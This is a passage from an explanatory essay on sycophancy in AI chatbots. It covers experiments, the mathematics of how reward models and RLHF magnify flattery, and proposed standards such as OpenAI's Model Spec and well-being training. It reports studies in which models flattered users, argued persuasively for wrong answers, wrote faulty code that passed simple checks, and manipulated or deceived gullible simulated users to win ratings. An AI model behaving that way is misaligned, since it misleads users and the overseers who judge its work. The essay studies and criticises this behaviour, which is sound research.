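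In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the other two experiments, people read a reply about an imaginary dispute and then wrote to the other person involved. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

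Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked their accuracy-first assistant for disagreeing or for its tone. Cheng's group varied tone separately from agreement and found that a warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to how highly people rated the answers or how right they felt they were, which suggests that people were responding to the agreement itself.

The experiments probably overstate how much more harm flattery does than a fair answer, because the critical chatbot used for comparison was also unfair. In the study's preprint, published under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing it to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though some participants must have been largely in the right. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took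 neutral replies as approval.

An assistant can also mislead people without praising them, by choosing examples that suit what they already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. People stated a guess, and a chatbot gave them another set that fitted the rule. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel they are on the right track, whereas 2-8-14 would have shown them their mistake.

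Suppose that 8-10-12 is a hundred times more likely to appear under the rule "rising by two" than under "any even numbers". A user who thinks the two rules are equally likely, and that the chatbot picks examples at random from those that fit the true rule, should now be 99% sure of "rising by two". The reasoning is valid, but the chatbot actually chose the example to fit the user's guess. A user who had guessed "any even numbers" would have seen examples chosen to fit that rule and become more confident in it instead. Although each user grows more confident, Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each rule across all such users does not change, so the group gets no closer to the true rule.

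In the experiment, 29.5% of people found the rule when the examples were random sets of even numbers. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1's default behavior, no better than the 8.4% who succeeded with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random condition than the others, which may have inflated its success rate, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain that way. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people discount some of a chatbot's flattery. A biased choice of examples is harder to discount because each example is true. A founder who asks whether companies that lose money on every sale can succeed might get an accurate list of the few that did.

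### What reward models learn

Sharma's group tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human and AI judgments. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each, they chose the most convincing of 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and compared it with answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is therefore partly due to the bare corrections' lack of explanation. Human raters, who had no internet access, also generally preferred the explained corrections but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

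Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward model will inherit a bias from its raters. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them matter. For each such pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average of

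ln(p / (1 − p))

is positive. If 65% of raters prefer praise for the loss-making business plan and 35% prefer criticism, this quantity is ln(65/35), or 0.62, and the praise scores 0.62 higher.

A reward model can favour corrections overall even if raters lean towards agreement in most pairs, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.28, so the reward model favours corrections. Raters who mildly like flattery but reject the worst of it could therefore still produce a sound reward model.

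Real reward models seem to favor sycophantic replies on some prompts, though not on most. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Training on those prompts would reward the language model for confirming users' mistakes.

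Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem gets worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, though they have not tested this. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and a user who rates the answers always shares it. The Chatbot Arena votes on mistaken moral claims fit this conjecture well, but those voters differ from the other groups in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, moving from paid raters to users' own ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, removes the need to guess what users meant but makes sycophancy more likely.

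### How training magnifies a small preference

A reward model that slightly prefers flattery can produce a chat model that flatters almost all the time. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal training multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty for drift. Let f be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove is that

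change in the share of flattering answers = Cov(f, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the earlier model's answers. Covariance is positive when two things tend to be high together. So training increases flattery exactly when flattering answers tend to be the ones with large values of e^(r/β).

Suppose the earlier model praises the business plan half the time, and praise scores 0.62 higher than criticism because raters prefer it by 65 to 35. With β at 1, praise gets a weight of e^0.62, or 1.86, and criticism a weight of 1. The new model then praises the plan 1.86/2.86 of the time, or 65%, which matches the raters. With β at 0.2, the weight on praise rises to e^(0.62/0.2), or about 22, and the new model praises the plan about 22/23 of the time, or 96%.

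The raters are the same in both cases, and only the penalty has changed.

The result also depends on how often the model praised the plan before training, because this kind of training amplifies a habit the model already has. With β at 0.2, a model that began by praising the plan 1% of the time would end up praising it 18% of the time, while one that never praised it would not learn to.

The second theorem covers gentle training, where β is large. Only average scores matter in that case, so if flattering answers score higher on average, a small enough amount of training will always increase flattery. With stronger training, a few very high scores can dominate, so flattery can increase even if it scores lower on average, or decrease even if it scores higher. Suppose every candid answer scores 0, while 99% of flattering answers score −0.1 and 1% score 2. Flattery scores lower on average, and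 with β at 1 training slightly reduces it. With β at 0.2, the rare high-scoring answers get a weight of e^10, about 22,000, and a model that initially flattered half the time ends up flattering more than 99% of the time. A developer who checks only the reward model's average scores would miss this increase.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues had a model write many answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others.

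The results for Claude 2 were mixed. Sharma's group found that some forms of sycophancy increased during its reinforcement learning, such as praising an argument more warmly when the user said they liked it. But when they used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a related model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. A reward model prompted to value truthfulness reduced sycophancy further, so some of the sycophancy that remained under the ordinary reward model was avoidable.

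#### When the reward model is wrong about people

Even when raters have no taste for flattery, training can exploit errors in the reward model, as it did in the Atari games. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a chat model against the smaller ones. The score from the small model kept rising. The score from the large one rose, levelled off and then fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the true score closely followed

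d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the answers have drifted from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d reaches a/2b, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons help, but a developer who has only the small model's score can't see where the peak is.

Such errors are likely to favor flattery. If raters often preferred supportive answers but few ever saw extravagant praise, a reward model trained on their choices may give that praise a high score, even though no rater would have liked it.

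Models can also learn sycophancy when an AI judge replaces human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote the rubrics without any instruction about sycophancy, but the one for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one model to show it and another to show its opposite. After 10 training steps, the two groups differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they agreed when they shouldn't have. After 1,000 steps the gap was nearly 3 points, and it went the same way for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy but doesn't necessarily do so.

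### Winning approval without helping

Besides doing more of what people like, a model trained to satisfy them may learn to make bad work look good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used standard RLHF to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. After training, people with a few minutes to check each answer approved more of them, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person would think to run.

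A model with this skill could get a high rating from a hurried user without praising the business plan, by producing a detailed forecast in which the losses are hard to find. People with more time to check might have caught more of the errors, but most users of a chat assistant don't spend even a few minutes checking.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied user ratings more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and trip booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Safety training helped in some settings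 but produced subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers simulated the users and decided how gullible to make them. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not show how often this happens in a commercial product.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, it should make models much more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested this in three families of small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a math or medical question as the user objected more and more insistently. The second measured how often it sided with the user on matters of opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third covered advice, including whether the model offered emotional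 validation or accepted the user's framing without question. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
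| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Before preference training, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increases in the advice test came when the models learned from example answers. OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

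Yang's group also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, confirmed that strengthening it generally made the models more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The example answers and the preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In each family, the four most sycophantic datasets were all example answers.

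The theorems explain part of this. Doubling the odds of agreement raises a model's agreement rate from 50% to 67%, but only from 92% to 96%, so models that are already sycophantic before preference training have little room to get worse. The theorems don't explain why the score sometimes fell. In all three families, the answers marked as better in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than those marked as worse, as the first premise predicts, but this bias was too weak to determine the result.

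#### Two kinds of giving way

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they have measured two different behaviours. The team tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave to every option.

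This let them separate how firmly a model held an answer from how far a user's claim moved it. Suppose a model favors the right answer by 3 units of log-odds, about 20 to 1, and "I think the answer is B" moves it 2 units towards B. It keeps its answer, while a model with a lead of 1 would switch, even though the claim moved both equally. Training after the base stage made these leads 2 to 20 times as large, so finished models switched less often, but they did not generally give the user's claim less weight. Even the base models deferred to claims in a prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong.

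Backing down in conversation, by contrast, appeared during training on example answers. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Fully trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and, depending on the model, between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was worst after training on example answers and preference training reduced it, while in an earlier OLMo family it grew at every stage.

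The two studies disagree about base models, which abandoned correct answers more often than any later version in Yang's test but mostly kept them in Yao's. Yang's simulated users kept arguing and cited sources, while Yao's only expressed doubt. Base models are also hard to test in conversation because they haven't learned to hold one. Both studies found, however, that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to back down and OLMo models more likely to, so its effect seems to depend on the developer's data and methods. Yao and colleagues also mention another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, in which models' tendency to back down grew mainly during preference training.

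#### How far the counter-evidence reaches

This is good evidence against blaming raters for most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because the models in Yang's study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and none had learned from the ratings of live users, the kind of training that OpenAI suspects made GPT-4o worse.

The example answers may also carry over preferences from earlier training. Developers of open models often use examples written by a leading commercial model that has already gone through preference training. If that model flatters people because raters liked flattery, a new model can pick up the habit by imitation before it is trained on any ratings. Yang's group couldn't trace this because commercial developers don't publish their data. As a first check, they measured a collection of human preferences from Stanford and found it less sycophantic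 than either kind of training data. That is slight evidence against the idea, but one dataset can't settle it.

Some sycophancy doesn't come from training on approval at any stage. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared 14 finished models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user in front of the question. The profile raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. These results fit OpenAI's suspicion that memory could make GPT-4o more sycophantic, though the users in the profiles were invented.

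The evidence supports the claim that training for approval can increase sycophancy when the reward favours agreement, and that it often fails to remove sycophancy the model already has. It does not support the broader claim that ratings create sycophancy. Sharma's group pointed out that reinforcement learning should train sycophancy out if the reward model strongly discouraged it. A developer who relies on user satisfaction has little with which to correct a model that already tended to agree before this training, because users like the agreement.

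### When the user is right

The obvious remedy is to penalise agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that keeps training from adding sycophancy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example where raters prefer praise by 65 to 35, subtracting 0.62 cancels their bias. They haven't tried this in training, and it requires a way to identify false beliefs. Without one, the penalty would also apply when a model agrees with people who are right.

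In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to resist objections can also make it worse at learning from evidence. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained four small models to resist objections, on four sets of questions. The training worked in 12 of the 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less likely to correct its mistakes when shown evidence. In the most striking case, a Llama model checking factual claims gave in to objections 33 percentage points less often, but accepted a correction backed by a reference note 54 points less often.

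Training the models to both resist pressure and use evidence helped, though not everywhere. Ma's group found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same model components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same Llama model improved at both on questions about obscure people and works.

The models also gave less weight to evidence when it came from the user. Before any of this training, the Llama model corrected 61% of its mistakes after reading a reference note, but only 54% when the user presented the same text as their own opinion. An assistant that has learned to distrust users would presumably correct even fewer, which matters because users often know things that it doesn't.

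Suppose an assistant tells a user that their business plan loses money on every sale. If the user replies "You're wrong, it'll work", they have given no new information, and the assistant should stand by its answer. If they reply that they forgot to include a monthly subscription that every customer pays, the assistant should redo the sums and may well have to agree that the plan is sound. The user will probably be pleased if the assistant gives way in either case, so a thumbs-up won't show whether it had a good reason to change its answer.

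## Definitions that look beyond satisfaction

If developers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether an assistant had a good reason to change its answer, they need another standard for judging the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, and researchers have proposed several more.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI had a written rule against flattery before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The February 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) described an assistant that doesn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant" but may "politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". In its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said its goal was models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". This definition goes beyond satisfaction because people can need an answer they won't enjoy.

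OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily a user can override them. Nobody can override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb. Users can override defaults, and for a guideline about style, a hint can be enough. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. The user's history can also count as a hint. Truthfulness is a firmer default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override it, because such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

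Under these rules, an assistant reviewing the business plan that loses money on every sale may adopt a warm tone if earlier chats show that the user likes one. But it must not conclude from them that the user would rather not hear about the losses. A founder who already knows the figures can still explicitly ask for a pep talk.

OpenAI also limits what the assistant should object to. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the rejected one begins with ethical questions for the founder to consider. So the assistant should tell people when their figures don't work without making them justify their line of business.

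OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the company's revisions to its *Model Spec*, including a section added in September 2025 called "No other objectives". This section commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. The October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) still aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as safety allowed, but it added a rule that the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI doesn't let users override this rule, even if they enjoy a chatbot that discourages them from seeing friends.

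The latest edition dates from October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's notices, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list doesn't include user satisfaction. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

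### Whether the models changed with the text

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, but by March 2026 it listed sycophancy among the things it assesses separately. That month it also published a test of how well its models follow the Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7, so two of the five grades can be lower. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

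These scores are weak evidence about flattery in particular. There are fewer than three conversations per clause, and they are short, everyday ones, whereas flattery may do the most harm over a long exchange. OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. The top-scoring model also did the grading, and it may interpret the Spec the same way in both roles. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, though they believe the improvement is real.

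Much less is public about training. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and avoids tying it to a particular training method. OpenAI also acknowledges that training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. None of these documents reveals how much weight users' ratings now carry.

OpenAI's release notes suggest that users' reactions still matter a great deal. In January 2026 the company cut the time one model spent thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". In March it announced that an update to tone and conversational flow "directly reflects user feedback". About two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which draw people into sending another message.

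On the day it published the latest Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot. The update applied to the Free and Go plans but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI was evidently still finding too much flattery in a current model eighteen months after the GPT-4o episode.

### Doing what you came for

In August 2025 OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a short post addressed to users. OpenAI wrote that it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. This is a better target than a thumbs-up because it refers to the user's purpose. For the business plan, however, it requires the candid answer only if the user came for a verdict. A user who came for encouragement could leave with praise and have done what they came for.

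The post also has an example closer to the hard case. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think it through rather than give an answer. An assistant that treated the resignation the same way would set out the losses, perhaps ask how long the user's savings would last, and leave the decision to them.

OpenAI added that it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. That brings back a measure on which the flattering GPT-4o had done well. That autumn, the company aimed to raise its number of daily users. This goal doesn't strictly contradict its promise not to optimise for unhelpful time on the site, since people may come back because ChatGPT serves them better, but OpenAI decides which use counts as beneficial.

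### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its account of helpfulness covers what the user is asking for now, the deeper goal behind the request, the unstated requirements a good answer should meet, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their well-being, including their "long-term flourishing". Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, someone we go back to because they do us good.

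Suppose a user asks for help with a resignation letter, and their business plan shows losses. A good friend would kindly mention the losses and then accept the user's decision. Only correcting the spelling would miss the user's deeper goal, and refusing to help with the letter would ignore their right to decide.

The standards can conflict, and Anthropic mostly asks Claude to weigh them case by case, so the constitution provides no single score. Anthropic said at publication that Claude uses the text to write training examples and rank possible answers, which means a model does much of the judging. Anthropic was already testing for sycophancy before then, and cited lower sycophancy when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier.

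### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, much as we expect an accountant to follow the standards of accountancy even when a client would prefer otherwise. A general chat model's role is that of an assistant.

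One reason they give is that preferences change. An assistant that serves informed preferences can handle users who change their minds after learning something, but not people who simply come to want different things. Suppose a cautious person grows to value adventure over security. They may be no better informed than before, so appealing to informed preferences doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve the old wish or the new one.

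Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what a good assistant does instead. It stays uncertain about what people want, and doesn't assume that a preference shown in one setting holds in another. When options are too different to rank, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind a request, which may matter more to the person than the request itself, and it takes other people's interests into account. For example, keeping a salary and leaving it for a risky venture may be too different to rank, but the user can't make an informed choice without knowing whether the venture loses money on every sale, which can be calculated.

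They don't want to abandon ratings. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do mathematics homework, they usually know how to trade one consideration against another, and a single score can represent those trade-offs well enough. They also argue that developers have misdescribed their own methods. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness or truthfulness are judging how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves, and a model can learn that standard from their choices.

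This describes the InstructGPT raters well, who worked from guidelines. It doesn't fit a thumbs-up in ChatGPT or a vote in Chatbot Arena, where nobody specifies a standard. By this account, OpenAI moved further from role-based alignment in 2025, when it added a separate reward signal based on users' clicks.

Developers would measure success by asking people whether an answer is what a good assistant would give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it a first step to train models on written principles, including principles collected from the public. Developers couldn't always go by a simple majority. Most users might enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, for example, but writers could reasonably object, and the developer might give them a veto. In our business plan example, the relative whom the user intends to ask for a loan has a similar claim to consideration but never rates the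 answer.

### Well-being as a training target

Anderson and colleagues ask every provider to supplement its current assistants with at least one widely available mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would switch this mode on themselves. By well-being they mean how far a conversation supports someone's life over the following days, weeks or longer, for instance through less regret, progress towards goals or more accurate beliefs. A conversation can do this even if it is uncomfortable at the time. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding, summaries and searches.

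The first step would be to ask consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Studies could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A user who had asked about a business plan might report a month later whether they regretted what they did. Developers would first use such answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only after researchers had validated the measure.

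Their example of what ratings miss is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can stop the user from looking honestly at the situation. Raters who score one answer at a time would not penalise it.

Anderson's group describe several training signals that could capture more than user satisfaction, some easier to obtain than others. The easiest comes from scoring individual answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. For example, an answer that recognised how much a business plan meant to the user, and then explained the plan's losses, would score well. Researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.

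A more expensive approach is to train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out for the user. Developers can then use changes in the prediction to reward each turn. In its simplest form,

bonus for a turn = Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

Suppose Φ is the predicted chance that the user will later be glad of their decision. If praise lowers Φ from 0.5 to 0.3, the assistant loses 0.2. If a warning then raises it to 0.7, the assistant gains 0.4. The bonuses add up to 0.2, the last prediction minus the first, so the assistant can't earn extra by doing damage and then repairing it. This method spreads a late signal over earlier turns, but developers must still specify what counts as a good outcome, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. A chat model could presumably also learn to exploit errors in the predictions, as it can with errors in a reward model.

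The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, which requires collecting outcomes over time.

Some people would keep training as it is and rely on product features such as a choice of roles. Anderson's group reply that these features would constantly be working against the model's tendency to seek approval, which it learned in training. A "coach" built on such a model might sound stern but still give in to the user.

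### When an assistant changes the person who judges it

Asking people later also has a problem, because months of conversation with an assistant may have changed what they want. They would then be judging the assistant by a standard it had influenced. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this affects any definition of alignment as satisfying preferences, since a system could meet the definition by teaching people to want whatever it supplies.

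Kanwal and Tran still want a system to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them. It shouldn't set a person's immediate wants too sharply against their deeper commitments, and they should be able to endorse what happened afterwards. It shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. The less certain it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open. Finally, its influence on their preferences must stay within a budget, B:

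sum over time of d(preferences with this assistant, preferences with a baseline) ≤ B

Here d is some measure of distance. A second limit applies to the distance at each moment.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose we score a user's wish to resign from 0 to 10 each week, and without any assistant it would stay at 5. A flattering assistant raises it to 5.5, then 6.2, then 7. The distances from that baseline are 0.5, 1.2 and 2, or 3.7 in total. A candid assistant that reveals the losses at once might cut the wish to 1 for all three weeks, which gives a total of 12. A budget of 5 would therefore allow the flattering assistant but not the candid one.

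If the baseline is instead a competent human adviser who would also have revealed the losses, the candid assistant's total falls to 0 and the flatterer's rises to 15.7. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, suggesting a human tutor as one possibility in education. But choosing a competent adviser requires a view of what good advice is, and the budget can't provide that view. Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately from preferences, which might let an assistant correct a mistake without using any of its budget. But they count practical goals as preferences, and resigning to start a company is a practical goal.

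The limit on false beliefs would catch the flatterer more directly. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A founder who gives a 60% chance of success to a business that later fails has an error of 0.36. If praise raises the founder's estimate to 90%, the error rises to 0.81. However, the minimum requirement is only that errors don't grow, so an assistant that corrected the spelling and left the founder's confidence unchanged would pass.

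Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They report no tests on users, and they leave the distance measure, the budget and the other tolerances to later work. They also think the requirements should depend on a system's influence, so simple preferences could still be enough for a tool that people use briefly.

### Objections and replies

Effects on well-being appear slowly, and measuring them takes many survey replies. Suppose 60% of one model version's users are glad of their decision a month later, compared with 62% of another's. The company would need about 4,800 replies for each version for the gap to be twice its standard error. If one user in twenty replies, it must ask nearly 100,000 people per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this to test finished models. But the replies would be poor training data, since each comes late and covers many answers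 at once, and the people who reply may not be representative.

Follow-ups could also become an excuse for surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept both difficulties and ask for voluntary questions that collect as little as possible. They mainly reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a strong argument for measuring outcomes, but the new measure might still not be accurate enough to train on.

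Another objection is that companies would decide what is good for their users. Anderson's group answer that users would choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Another drawback of a voluntary mode is that the people who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to switch it on.

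OpenAI responds by having its models follow instructions within limits rather than act on their own idea of what benefits society. It argues that it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Someone still has to set those limits, and although OpenAI collects public comments on the Spec and any employee can propose a change, the company approves the final text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, which would be a considerable change from consultation.

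Refusing to make value judgements doesn't work well either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule, from earlier research by Carroll and others, that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. They expect it to recommend doing nothing in most real situations. In the business plan example, even a warning could fail the test if the user might come to value the venture above any income.

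The hardest objection to answer is that a written standard has no effect until answers are scored against it, usually by a rater or a model that learned partly from ratings. OpenAI's graders could reward validation, as the AI-written rubric for supportiveness did. Guo and Wolfe tried to limit this by writing sample answers, having people label them as compliant or not, and reviewing by hand any case where the grader's verdict differed from the label.

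That procedure still depends on human judgement, but people can check that judgement against the standard. Zhi-Xuan's distinction between a standard and the evidence for it is useful here. If a rater passes an answer that hides the losses, a colleague can point out that the rater misapplied the rule. A colleague couldn't correct a user's thumbs-up for the same answer in this way, because the user did like it.

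### Closer to the older meanings, or better products

"Faithfulness to human intent", one of the values in the latest Model Spec, is close to Christiano's 2018 definition of an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. But OpenAI assesses this faithfulness by what models do, as Leike's group proposed the same year. OpenAI doesn't return to the 2014 definition. In March 2026 it described benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

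Anthropic's use of "alignment" is closer to the 2014 sense. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own. Because training may fail to instil those values, it also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight. MIRI had asked for both, but it also wanted a theory before anyone relied on such a system, and Anthropic's constitution isn't that kind of theory.

Kanwal and Tran revive another of MIRI's worries, that a system may win approval by influencing the people who give it. Their examples are recommendation feeds and chatbot companions, which have this effect without any plan to deceive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also take the dangers of powerful AI seriously, but instead of one machine aligned with all of humanity, they favor many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role.

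The August 2025 post and the proposed well-being mode set standards for product quality. An assistant that met either would be better than one built on ratings alone, and would help someone about to resign over a bad business plan. But even if an assistant met both standards with every current user, its developer would still not know how it would behave if it became too capable for people to check.
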